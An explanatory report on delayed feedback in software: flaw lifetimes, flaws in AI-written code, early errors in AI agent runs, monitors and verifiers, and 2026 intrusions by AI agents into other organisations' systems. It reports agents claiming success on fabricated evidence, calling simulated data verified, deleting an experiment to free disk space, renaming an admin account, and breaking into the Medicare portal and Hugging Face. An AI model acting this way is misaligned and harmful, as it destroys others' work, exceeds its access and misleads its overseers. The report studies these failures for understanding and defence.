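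Delay makes a code reviewer's record look better than it is, both to her and to her manager, and the longer the delay, the better it looks. Suppose that in one year she reads code containing ten latent flaws and catches four. Of the six she missed, one comes to light before the year ends. She appears to have caught four flaws out of five, or 80%, when the true figure is 40%. If none of the missed flaws had surfaced that year, her apparent rate would have been 100%.

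Someone who rates a chatbot's answers for training usually doesn't learn what came of them. She can check a date or a calculation, but she judges advice about a quarrel with a relative by how helpful and kind it sounds, and she won't find out whether the user took it or how it went. Rating 10,000 such answers makes her faster and more consistent, but she still can't learn which ones helped. Developers then train models on these immediate ratings. The claim that raters judge poorly for this reason is an inference from other professions, and the size of the effect will differ between rating tasks.

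People can badly misjudge their own work even without a long wait for the outcome. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, published in 2025 by the AI research organisation METR, describes a trial in which sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI.

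The developers had no comparison, because nobody does the same task twice, once with AI and once without. Delay can't explain their error, since most tasks took hours rather than months. When failures appear late, people also lack such a comparison, and they do not yet have the result.

The slowdown is out of date as a measure of AI tools. In February 2026, METR reported on a follow-up trial and said that AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier. But it considered the new data unreliable, partly because some developers held back tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI, which made the effect of AI harder to measure.

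### Judgement without quick outcomes

Some professions judge well even though outcomes take decades to appear. Epidemiologists worked out that smoking causes lung cancer, which usually appears after many years of smoking. No doctor could have learned this reliably by intuition from her own patients. In 1950, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared the smoking histories of people who already had lung cancer with those of other hospital patients. This let them study decades of past smoking without waiting decades for new cases. The method needs records or memories of what people did earlier and enough cases of the disease, so it can't give warning before the first harm.

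Statistical methods help with weak cues, which people use inconsistently. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared experts' judgements with those of a formula or other mechanical rule. The rule did better in 63 studies, the experts in 8, and the rest showed no difference. Consistency accounts for much of the advantage. Sterman found a modest version of the same effect in the beer game. Formulas fitted to the players' own orders repeated the players' mistakes but were more consistent, and replacing the players with them lowered costs by about 5%.

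However, Kahneman and Klein list demanding conditions for building such a rule, including a reliable measure of the outcome, a body of similar cases, and circumstances that won't change soon. A company that replaces its AI model every six months may not have enough similar cases by the time the outcomes arrive. Kahneman and Klein also warn that people supervising an algorithm tend to become passive and less vigilant.

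Feedback can improve even when outcomes don't arrive any earlier. In *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments*, Sengupta and Abdel-Hamid (1993) had people manage simulated software projects. Earlier studies of similar tasks had found that showing people only their results didn't improve their performance. Some participants instead received *cognitive feedback*, which is information about how the parts of the task relate to each other and to one's own decisions. Others received *feedforward*, which is guidance given before they decide. Those given cognitive feedback did best, followed by those given feedforward. In the beer game, the equivalent of cognitive feedback would be a display of everything a player has ordered but not yet received. *Experimental Economics and Supply-Chain Management*, a survey of experiments with the game, suggests similar remedies, such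 as sharing data on stocks and sales with every player, as well as shortening the delays.

Once researchers had written down the cues behind the nurses' intuition, they built a training programme around them, so new nurses no longer had to discover each sign through their own cases. A company could similarly train its reviewers on flaws that took other companies years to find.

Klein's *premortem* doesn't require past cases. Before a team carries out a plan, its members imagine that the plan has ended in disaster and spend two minutes writing down why. The method is based on evidence that people think of more criticisms when they treat an outcome as certain. If the invoicing company's developers had imagined in March that strangers were reading customers' invoices, one of them might well have tried changing the number in the page's address. But the criticisms aren't necessarily better, and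 a team can only imagine kinds of failure it already understands.

Airports create quick feedback artificially. Security staff almost never see a real bomb on an X-ray, so the software at many checkpoints inserts fake images of weapons and immediately shows screeners whether they caught them. A software company could plant known flaws in the code its reviewers read and tell them the same afternoon what they missed. That would give the reviewer who caught four flaws in ten a much better estimate of her true score, at least for the types of flaw the company knows how to plant.

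## Security flaws in AI-written code

Researchers can often date both a software flaw and its repair because programmers record every change. Most use git, a program that stores each change as a *commit* with a date, an author and a short message. A flaw's *lifetime* is the time between the commit that introduced it and the commit that corrected it. The lifetime covers most of the feedback delay, but not the time users then take to install the corrected version.

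### How long flaws in human-written code last

The commit that fixes a flaw is usually easier to find than the one that introduced it, because the fix's commit message or a public report often links it to the flaw. To estimate when a flaw entered the code, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, used a git command that shows which commit last changed each line of a program. They ran it on the lines that a fix removed and on the lines around those it added. This often turned up several earlier commits, so they averaged the commits' dates, weighting each by how often it came up. If two of the lines were last changed in 2014 and one in 2017, the estimate is 2015.

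They checked this method on 1,171 flaws whose origins other people had already traced. Single estimates were often wrong by years, but the errors largely cancelled out, so the estimated average lifetime was only 117 days too long. The method therefore works for averages over many flaws but not for individual ones.

Alexopoulos and colleagues calculated the lifetimes of about 5,400 publicly reported security flaws in eleven open-source projects. The average lifetime was 1,501 days, or just over four years, but it varied widely between projects.

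| Project | Average lifetime | Median lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium (web browser) | 2.1 years | 1.6 years |
| Firefox (web browser) | 3.7 years | 3.0 years |
| Linux kernel (core of an operating system) | 4.7 years | 3.7 years |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 7.1 years | 6.9 years |
| Tcpdump (network analysis) | 8.7 years | 8.9 years |

Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, used commit records to date when each bug was introduced, instead of estimating it. When Linux kernel developers fix a bug, they often add a line to the commit message identifying the commit that introduced it. Qu collected 125,183 pairs of fixes and bug-introducing commits. The bugs lasted 2.1 years on average, with a median of 0.7 years, and the longest lasted 20.7 years. The average is three times the median because about 13.5% of the bugs lasted more than five years.

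Qu's records cover bugs of all kinds, and only 158 have a number from the public catalogue of security flaws. In Alexopoulos and colleagues' data, security flaws in the kernel lasted more than twice as long. Differences in method may explain part of the gap, but people also notice a bug that crashes their computer, while a missing security check causes no trouble until someone attacks. Qu's records also cover only about 28% of the commits that mention a fix, since developers don't always name the commit that introduced the bug.

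A fix introduced one of the bugs in Qu's data. In August 2006 a developer removed a line from the kernel's networking code to stop it from freezing. The kernel then sometimes counted the same use of an object twice but released it only once, so it never freed the memory. Another developer corrected this in August 2025 and noted that he could reproduce the problem by running a particular test in a loop for about 20 minutes. The harm could have appeared long before those 19 years were up if someone had run the right test.

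### Why recent code looks quickly repaired

In Qu's data, kernel bugs introduced in 2010 lasted 9.9 years on average, those from 2014 lasted 3.9 years, and those from 2022 lasted 0.8 years. This drop does not show that developers have become twelve times faster at finding bugs. Qu points out that nobody in January 2026 could have found a bug from 2022 that had lasted ten years. The long-lived bugs from 2022 are still in the code and will enter the average only when someone finds them.

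The size of this effect follows from another finding by Alexopoulos and colleagues. For all but the longest-lived 2% of flaws, lifetimes closely follow an *exponential distribution*, which means that a hidden flaw's chance of surfacing next month doesn't depend on its age. Suppose a thousand flaws enter a program on the same day, with lifetimes that follow this distribution and average 1,501 days. The next table shows what an analyst would find at different times.

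| Years since the flaws entered the code | Share found so far | Average lifetime of those found | Share of those found that lasted under a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39% | 0.9 years | 56% |
| 5 | 70% | 2.0 years | 31% |
| 10 | 91% | 3.1 years | 24% |
| After all have come to light | 100% | 4.1 years | 22% |

The flaws are the same in every row. After two years, the analyst would conclude that flaws last eleven months on average, but the true average is over four years.

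Qu considers it fairer to compare the share of bugs that people found within a year, which rose from 31% for 2014 to 69% for 2022, and sees the rise as real progress. Some of it probably is, because automatic testing tools spread through kernel development in those years. But the last column of the table shows that this share also starts high and falls as people find older bugs, because it leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet. Qu's figure for 2010 is 0%, probably because developers did not yet routinely name the commit that caused a bug.

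Medical researchers face a similar problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. They can allow for it because they know how many patients there are, but nobody knows how many undiscovered flaws a program contains.

### Tracing published flaws to AI tools

Until recently, nobody counted the flaws that AI tools had put into published software, according to Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*. SSLab, a laboratory at the university, now counts them in a public tracker called the Vibe Security Radar. The name comes from *vibe coding*, in which people leave most of the programming to an AI tool.

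Georgia Tech SSLab's *About Vibe Security Radar* describes the method. The researchers start from public security advisories, find the commit that fixed each flaw, and trace the faulty lines back to the commit that introduced them, using the same git command as Alexopoulos and colleagues. They then check whether that commit carries an AI tool's signature, such as a co-author line or a bot's email address. Finally, they use a language model to judge from the fix whether the AI-signed commit caused the flaw or only changed the same file.

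The tracker counted 6 such flaws in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* gives a latest total of 78 for the period from 1 May 2025 to 24 March 2026, of which 43 are critical or high in severity. The public version still ended on that date when Panorama's Italian article *Vibe Coding* described it in the summer of 2026.

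One entry concerns OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people can reach through chat services. Its owner could restrict access to a list of approved users, but when the list was empty, two versions from February 2026 let in people they should have refused. Someone found this flaw within weeks. The tracker could hardly contain many flaws that took a long time to find, because most AI-written code is too new.

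AI tools were writing more code, and more of the existing code had been in use long enough for people to find its flaws, so the rise from 6 to 35 in two months doesn't mean the tools became six times as likely to introduce flaws. The count also depends on which software people examine. Half of the ten most recent entries on the tracker concern OpenClaw.

The true number is higher. Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, told Infosecurity Magazine that some AI output leaves no trace, such as the suggestions GitHub Copilot makes while a person types. Developers also remove AI signatures. OpenClaw has more than 300 security advisories and relies heavily on AI-written code, but the researchers could confirm AI's part in only about 20. Zhao estimates that the total for open-source software is five to ten times what the tracker shows, or roughly 400 to 700 flaws. Only 24% of the advisories came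 with a fix that the researchers could trace, and the tracker can't cover programs whose code is secret.

Zhao's estimate allows for missing signatures. It does not include flaws that nobody has found yet.

### How many flaws are still to come?

If flaws in AI-written code last as long as human-written ones, 1,501 days on average, then as a rough estimate about 39% of the flaws in two-year-old AI-written code would have surfaced by now. The share would be 62% with Chromium's average lifetime and 24% with OpenSSL's.

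Little AI-written code is two years old. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, collected about 302,600 commits with AI signatures from 6,299 projects. Almost half were less than three months old, and only 6% were older than nine months. If flaws in these commits last as long as flaws in human-written code, people had found only about 8% of them when the study ended.

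This calculation assumes that people look for flaws in AI-written code as hard as they look in Linux or Firefox, which is doubtful because many AI-written programs are small and get far less attention. Even within the Linux kernel, Qu found that bugs lasted 1.4 years on average in graphics code, which has its own automatic testing, and 4.2 years in the code for a type of network common in cars.

AI-written code may also lack an author who maintains it. A second analysis in *Who Writes the Bugs?* (Qu, 2026) found that kernel bugs lasted 0.88 years if the person who introduced them also fixed them, and 2.59 years if someone else did. Ownership may not fully explain the difference, since authors probably notice the easy bugs soon after writing them. But AI agents seldom maintain their own code. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that humans made 87.7% of the later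 commits that changed code written by agents.

Other factors could shorten a flaw's lifetime. If an AI tool makes the same mistake in many projects, a person who finds it in one can search for it in the others. Developers may also rewrite AI-written code sooner, which can remove a flaw without anyone knowing it was there.

Finally, lifetimes are known only for flaws that people eventually found. If some flaws are never found, the shares found so far are lower than these estimates.

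### Looking for flaws without waiting

*Static analysis*, in which a program checks code for suspicious patterns without running it, can find flaws before anyone exploits them. Liu and colleagues used it on the files that each AI-signed commit changed, before and after the change. They found 484,366 new issues. About 89% of these were maintenance problems, such as unused variables, and 22,687 were security issues. The commits introduced about one and a half times as many security issues as they removed.

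Of the issues that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7% were still present in the latest version of the code. The share was similar for issues less than three months old (21%) and those more than nine months old (23%). Most of the issues that disappear therefore seem to do so within a few months, while the rest remain. However, the age groups contain different commits, so the comparison doesn't show how one group changes over time. In a manual check of 99 issues, 14% were false alarms. A security warning also doesn't prove that an attacker could exploit the program.

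The study did not compare AI agents with human programmers, and Panorama notes that the Vibe Security Radar doesn't either. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compared changes that projects had accepted from agents and from people. In every quarter it examined, a smaller share of the agents' changes had introduced a bug, although the difference was statistically significant only in the fourth. The paper suggests that better AI models may explain why the agents' share fell over time. But researchers can identify a change that introduced a bug only after someone has fixed the bug, and there has been the least time to fix bugs from the newest changes.

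Researchers have also measured how long agents' code lasts before someone changes it. *Will It Survive?* (2026) followed 648,959 lines in 215 projects and found that people did not change agents' code sooner than human code. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* shows that the size of any difference depends on how researchers define and count changes, and it finds no sign that agents' code needs more bug fixes. These results are evidence against the idea that developers soon discard AI-written code. They are weak evidence about latent flaws, because nobody corrects a flaw before finding it. The invoice page's code, for example, went unchanged for more than six months.

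### Later effects on the people who maintain the code

Some problems caused by hurried programming appear only when another developer has to change the code. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) avoided a long wait by having other developers change the code straight away. Their experiment had 151 participants, 95% of them professionals. The first group added a feature to a web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. New participants then received one of these solutions at random and had to extend it without AI.

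The second group took about as long, and produced code of about the same quality, whether or not the earlier developer had used AI. In the first stage, using AI had reduced the median completion time by 30.7%, apparently without making the code harder for the next developer to change. However, Borg and colleagues ran the experiment in late 2024, before coding agents became common. The experiment covered only one round of changes to a small amount of code and did not test security.

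*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied whole projects over many months. It compared 806 projects that had adopted Cursor, a program for writing code with an AI agent, with 1,380 similar projects that had not. The study identified adopters by their Cursor settings files and measured how much more they changed than the other projects over the same period. This difference shows the effect of Cursor only if both groups would otherwise have developed in the same way.

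In the first month, adopters of Cursor added three to five times as many lines of code as they would have without it. This gain disappeared after two months. Static analysis warnings rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and these increases lasted. A further analysis suggested that the accumulated problems slowed later work. A team that judged Cursor after four weeks would have seen the full increase in output but very little of the harm.

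The two studies are compatible. Borg and colleagues gave everyone the same task, while a project that adopts an agent may take on far more code. Each feature can be as easy to maintain as before even if the project becomes harder to understand. The amount of code doesn't seem to be the only cause, however, since He and colleagues still found that complexity increased after allowing for the pace of development. Neither study measured how long security flaws last, but reviewers will probably miss more of them in code that is harder to follow.

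### Are lifetimes getting shorter?

In 2026 AI was both writing code and finding security flaws. Zhao told Infosecurity Magazine that a single AI tool, Anthropic's Claude Code, had written over 4% of the previous month's public commits on GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. Anthropic reported that another of its systems, Claude Mythos Preview, had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed for decades. This is the company's account of its own model, but others can check such claims once the flaws and their fixes are public.

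Finding and correcting old flaws makes software safer, but it also raises the average lifetime of corrected flaws, which makes the project's record look worse. Suppose a project corrects 100 flaws a year with an average lifetime of two years. If an AI system finds 20 more, each 20 years old, and the project corrects those too, the average for that year rises to five years.

Alexopoulos and colleagues had expected a similar jump, followed by a fall, after developers began to use *fuzzing*, in which a program feeds another program large numbers of unusual inputs until it fails. They found neither in the Linux kernel. This may be partly because each new fuzzing method uncovers more old flaws. One researcher reported a batch of flaws in the kernel's USB code in 2017 and a new batch in 2019, and others later found more in code that people had already tested extensively. AI searches may follow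 the same pattern, with each new model finding flaws that the last one missed.

The available figures can't show whether lifetimes are getting shorter. Lifetimes seem to grow when researchers group flaws by the year they were fixed. Alexopoulos and colleagues found an increase of about 43 days a year, and kernel bugs fixed in 2025 had lasted an average of 2.8 years, compared with 2.1 years over the whole period. But such an average rises whenever developers fix old flaws. If researchers instead group flaws by the year they entered the code, as Qu did, lifetimes seem to shrink, because recent flaws that will last a long time are not yet in the data.

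A tool that finds flaws as soon as someone writes them would eliminate the delay. Qu trained a model on kernel commits up to 2023 and tested it on commits from 2024. It flagged 92.2% of those that had introduced a bug and 1.2% of the others. Qu's figures imply that about half the test commits had introduced bugs, compared with about 9% of all kernel commits. At the 9% rate, roughly one alarm in eight would be false, which is still low enough to be useful. But the model learned from bugs that people had found, so it may miss kinds that people have never found.

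Faster discovery reduces the number of undiscovered flaws only if it outpaces the growth in new ones. By Little's law, if AI doubles the monthly number of new flaws and halves the average time they go undiscovered, the number of undiscovered flaws stays the same. Attackers can use the same tools to find flaws, and even a flaw that AI finds quickly remains open to attack until the project fixes it and users install the new version.

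## Early errors in long tasks done by AI agents

An agent can write a security flaw that lasts for years after the task ends. Other mistakes cause harm during the task, because the agent bases the rest of its work on them. The delay then lasts minutes or hours and is easier to count in steps. In a typical step, the agent writes out some reasoning, takes one action (such as running a command), and receives the result. The record of these steps is the agent's *trajectory*, which researchers can read afterwards to find where the work went wrong.

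*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to build a website inside an existing project. At step 2, its command to move into the project's folder failed without printing an error. The agent continued as if the command had worked and wrote every page of the site in the wrong folder. These steps produced no errors because a computer will store a web page in any folder. At step 23, the agent tried to save the finished site to the project's history, and an error message finally showed that it was in the wrong place.

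Zhao and colleagues studied 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. An AI model drafted the labels for each run, and two people checked them. The median run lasted 27 steps. The median step was 7 for the decisive error, about 12 for the point after which the agent never recovered, and about 16 for the first visible sign of trouble. Recovery may still have been possible in runs where the agent never recovered.

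Early errors stay hidden partly because the later steps make sense if the first assumption is true. In 58% of the failures, the agent already had the information it needed to avoid the decisive error. The most common cause was acting on an unchecked assumption. Terminal-Bench also tests only the final state of the computer, so its scoring doesn't flag an error at step 7 when it happens. The agent's own account can't replace a test, since in 26% of the failed runs it claimed success based on fabricated evidence.

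### Why multiplying success rates misleads

People often explain the difficulty of long tasks with a formula. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and a single error ruins the task, the probability of completing *n* steps is *p*^*n*. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would complete about 90% of 10-step tasks, but only about 37% of 100-step tasks.

The formula leaves out recovery. If the agent corrects nine errors out of ten before they do lasting damage, only one step in a thousand ruins the task, and the agent completes 90% of 100-step tasks. Recovery is common in practice. Zhao and colleagues found that in 71% of successful runs, the agent had recovered from at least one error.

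The formula also treats every step as an independent trial with the same chance of error. In real runs, mistakes cluster, so an agent's average error rate is a poor predictor of how many of its tasks will fail.

### What happens after the first mistake

The most detailed evidence on recovery comes from *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which collected 2,518 runs. These were 1,851 computer-use tasks from Terminal-Bench (averaging 33 steps), 565 software repairs from SWE-bench (averaging 28) and 102 biological data analyses from BixBench (averaging 10). The longest run had 200 steps.

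In this study, a step counted as a mistake if it met three conditions. The agent had to commit to a decision, not just look something up. The decision had to be wrong on the evidence available at the time, not just in hindsight. And it had to lead away from any path that could still solve the task. Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between the first two was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where it was.

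Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs in which they made a mistake. In 38.5% of those runs, the agent never acknowledged its first mistake in its written reasoning, based on a review of the rest of the run by AI models. Error messages prompted most of the acknowledgements. Without an error message, agents caught their mistakes about one time in seven. Rahman and colleagues call the findings on recovery and detection "directional" because they come from smaller samples than the paper's main results.

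The overall recovery rate of 30.5% combines two kinds of task. Agents recovered in 72% of the software runs with a mistake and 19% of the computer-use runs with one, which were more than three times as numerous. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A failing software test exposes an error even if the agent's reasoning has missed it, and a passing test confirms the repair. Noticing the mistake made almost no difference to recovery. Software agents recovered 76% of the time whether or not they had noticed, and computer-use agents recovered 18% of the time if they had and 16% if they hadn't. An agent may see that something is wrong and still misjudge the cause, or have no way to check its repair.

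In about 43% of the failed runs, the work went wrong gradually, and the annotators found no single decisive mistake. The first mistake doesn't always come early. In the part of the collection that Rahman and colleagues published as a benchmark called TRAVERSE, its median position was step 7 in failed computer-use runs, which had a median length of 24 steps, but step 14 in failed software runs, which had a median length of 23. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that first errors also tended to come late in simulated customer-service conversations, where agents often broke a company rule or misread a new request after a good start.

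### How mistakes cluster

Rahman and colleagues also calculated how often a mistake follows a correct step and how often it follows another mistake. These two rates determine the share of steps that would be wrong in the long run. Call that share *w*. In software tasks, a step is wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one, so

*w* = 0.030 × (1 − *w*) + 0.404 × *w*,

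which gives *w* = 0.030 / (0.030 + 0.596), or about 5%. The same calculation gives about 11% for computer use.

| | Software tasks | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a wrong step after a correct one | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Chance of a wrong step after a wrong one | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Long-run share of wrong steps, calculated | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| Share of wrong steps in the labelled runs | 4.3% | 10.9% |
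| Average number of wrong steps in a row, calculated | 1.7 | 2.4 |

On these figures, an agent returns to correct steps after about two wrong ones, yet most computer-use runs with a mistake still fail. This happens because each step is labelled according to what the agent knew at the time. In the website task, a well-written page could count as a correct step even though it went into the wrong folder. A short series of wrong steps can therefore leave behind a false assumption or a damaged file that spoils many later correct steps. About 84% of the failed software and computer-use runs ended on a step that looked correct.

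The jump from 3.0% to 40.4% doesn't prove that one mistake causes the next, because mistakes would also cluster in certain runs if some tasks were far too hard for the agent. If every computer-use step after a correct one had the same 5.3% chance of being wrong, only about 18% of runs of average length would contain no mistake, but 55% contained none. Differences in run length explain part of this gap, and differences in task difficulty probably contribute too.

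*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that early errors cause later failure. In its experiment, a small language model answered questions by following links through a network of facts, using several different methods to choose the next link. All the methods did equally well when the first choice was forced to be correct, and all failed when it was forced to be one that looked promising but led to the wrong part of the network. When the model chose freely, it did better and recovered more often if it could simulate the results of a choice before committing to it. It could do this because the network was fully known in advance, which is rarely true of a company's computer system.

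### A solved task that destroyed an experiment

An early error can also do harm that doesn't affect whether the task succeeds. In one run that Rahman and colleagues describe, an agent was building a software project when the disk filled up. It deleted the largest directory it could find to make room, then finished the job. The benchmark scored the run as solved, but the agent had deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment, destroying weeks of computation.

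The run came from a set of test tasks, so the loss was presumably confined to a test environment. But on a real server, the loss might go unnoticed until a researcher looked for the results. By then the agent would have finished and reported a successful build.

Such cases were rare in the collection. A search for unsafe actions found 65 across all the runs. None was necessary for the task, and three quarters were irreversible. Between 3 and 14 of the runs scored as solved included an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which AI model judged them. More than half of the 65 unsafe actions were in steps that the annotators had labelled correct, so even a step-by-step search for mistakes could miss them.

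### Evidence that agents did not use

Some failed runs contain a warning well before the end. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failures of multi-agent systems. In the 88 runs where they could measure positions in steps, the fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through, and the median gap between fault and symptom was 67% of the run.

That gap is long partly because they defined a symptom as the moment when the system delivered its wrong result, or when the run ended, rather than the first sign of trouble. In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), evidence contradicting the error appeared before then. The agents acted on this evidence in only seven runs. In 41, an agent received it and never mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One such agent noted that its distances to several gyms were "simulated" and still reported the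 gyms as verified.

An agent or tool flagged an error in 29 of the 95 runs, but no response in any run removed the false information completely. The agents typically made a new plan that still relied on it.

An AI model, Claude, did all the annotation, and Wang and colleagues report no check of its reliability against human annotators following the same instructions. They did compare its results with existing human labels for the 88 runs, and the two agreed to within one step in 59% of cases. Claude placed the fault earlier in 37 runs and later in 11. Some disagreement is natural, because Claude looked for the first error that led to the failure, whereas the human labels mark the step whose correction would have prevented it.

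Studying only failed runs can't show whether agents ignore warnings more often in them than in successful ones. Zhao and colleagues compared the two and found visible error signals in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Among runs with these signals, agents responded to at least one in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed runs before recovery became impossible.

### Finding the decisive step

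The attribution delay is the time it takes to find the fault after a run has failed. The human labels that Wang and colleagues used come from *Who&When*, a benchmark for finding such faults. It contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents, each labeled with the agent responsible and the decisive step. A program must read a run and name the same step.

An early error is hard to locate when its symptoms appear late. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, show a run in which a wrong click at step 12 opened an irrelevant page, and the agent spent the following steps trying to recover. Those later steps look worse than the click, so a program that scores each step separately tends to mark one of them as the error.

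In their tests on Who&When, the language model GPT-4o found the decisive step in 15% of the shorter runs and 7% of the longer ones when it read the whole run at once. The most elaborate prompting method raised these figures to 39% and 22%. Newer models also did poorly on TRAVERSE. The table shows how often three of the six models that Rahman and colleagues tested named exactly the right step in a failed run.

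| Model | Software tasks | Computer use | Biological data analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 29.9% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 32.3% | 63.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 24.6% | 39.5% |

The biology runs were much shorter, which probably explains most of the difference. In almost half of the software runs, GPT-5.5 placed the mistake within three steps of its actual location, which is close enough to help a person who is debugging. On the 1,000 mostly short runs of AgentProcessBench, the best of 20 models found the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, 65.8% of the time.

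Telling whether a software run had failed at all was easier but still unreliable. GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failures, but about two in five of the runs it flagged were correct. Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two thirds of the failures.

### What small trained verifiers add

A *verifier* is a model that judges another model's work. Rahman and colleagues trained a small one, called Scout, on 1,904 labelled runs. About 96% of the steps in the software runs are correct, so a verifier that approves everything is right about nearly every step but never finds a mistake. To discourage this, they multiplied the share of correct steps that Scout recognised in failed runs by the share of wrong steps it caught, so that approving everything earns zero for this part of the reward.

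Rahman and colleagues report that Scout locates first mistakes better than much larger general models. They also used it to choose among several finished attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench, the attempts it chose succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6, a difference of seven or eight tasks out of 89. On SWE-bench, its choices succeeded 78.0% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the best single agent in the comparison. Scout has to wait for all the attempts to finish before choosing the best one, so this use improves the result but doesn't expose any mistake sooner. It is also safe only if a rejected attempt can't do lasting damage.

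Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues developed a method that needs no labelled steps for training. It gives each step a suspicion score by comparing a small open model's internal representation of that step with its representations of steps from other failed runs. It then passes suspicion back from later steps to the earlier ones they draw on, as measured by the model's *attention*, the weights that control how much one piece of text affects the processing of another. The method found the decisive step in 48% of the shorter Who&When runs and 34% of the longer ones. The test set included only about 29 of the longer runs, so the 34% represents roughly ten correct answers.

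Another method needs no additional training. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a model before and after reinforcement learning. If training has made an action more likely, the action probably tends to lead to success, so the ratio of the two probabilities can serve as a score for each step. On Who&When, this score came close to the accuracy of a method trained specifically to find errors. But computing it requires both versions of a model, and most developers do not release the earlier one.

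### Shortening the delay inside a task

The easiest improvement is often to make the environment report errors clearly. If the agent building the website had checked the name of its current folder after step 2, it would have had the evidence 20 steps sooner. Software tests provide this kind of feedback automatically, but they detect only violations of requirements that someone thought to specify.

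Checking a run in progress has proved harder. Zhao and colleagues gave an AI model the beginning of a run and asked whether the run was already unrecoverable. When the model judged a run unrecoverable, it was right 82% of the time. But it recognised only 18% of unrecoverable runs when it knew just the name of the task, and 29% when it also had the main requirements. It flagged fewer than one in ten failed runs before they became unrecoverable.

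False alarms also add up when a monitor checks often. Early in successful runs, Zhao and colleagues' monitor raised a false alarm 2% to 3% of the time. If it checked each run 30 times and its errors were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm in 45% to 60% of successful runs. Errors within a run are probably related, so the true share would be lower. Developers would still have to decide how many interruptions are acceptable.

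Wang and colleagues estimate that an independent reviewer reading the evidence the agents ignored could have caught 74% of the failures in their study. They did not rerun the agents with such a reviewer, so nobody knows how many of those failures it would have prevented.

After an error is found, a *restore point*, a saved copy of an earlier state, can save the agent from starting over. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated it. A restored agent therefore also needs to know what went wrong.

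A restore point also covers only what someone has saved. Returning the agent to an earlier step would not have brought back the deleted experiment unless a copy existed elsewhere. Restoring the agent's memory to a point before it made a payment may also cause it to pay again.

Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some software. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed that account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer. Restoring the agent to the moment before this mistake would have let it ask the right person, but it would not have changed the account's name back.

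## Tracing late harms to AI actions: the unauthorised intrusions of 2026

When an agent fails at its own task, investigators can read its whole trajectory. In 2026, however, several AI agents harmed other people by entering their computer systems without permission. The owner of such a system sees only what the agent did there, while the agent's developer has the whole trajectory but may have no reason to read it.

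| Agent's developer and system entered | Intrusion (2026) | What followed | From intrusion to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | Anthropic disclosed the incidents on 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Google: an agent using its Gemini model | May | Confirmation in September | 3 to 5 months |
| OpenAI: Medicare statistics portal, Australia | 18 June | OpenAI knew by 12 August and told the agency on 10 September | 97 days |
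| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | 10 days until OpenAI's role became public |

Anthropic's incidents happened during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). For these and the Gemini case, the dates give only the total delay. The timelines for the two OpenAI cases are much more detailed and show which stages took up the time.

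### The Medicare portal

Services Australia runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. In June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, the agent first failed to get non-public data from another health body. It then broke into Services Australia's statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

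Nobody at the agency noticed the intrusion. OpenAI found it in its own records while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and had documented the case by 12 August. Because the evidence was OpenAI's own record of the run, OpenAI discovered the intrusion and identified the agent at the same time. It began the review after the attack on Hugging Face and might not have done so otherwise.

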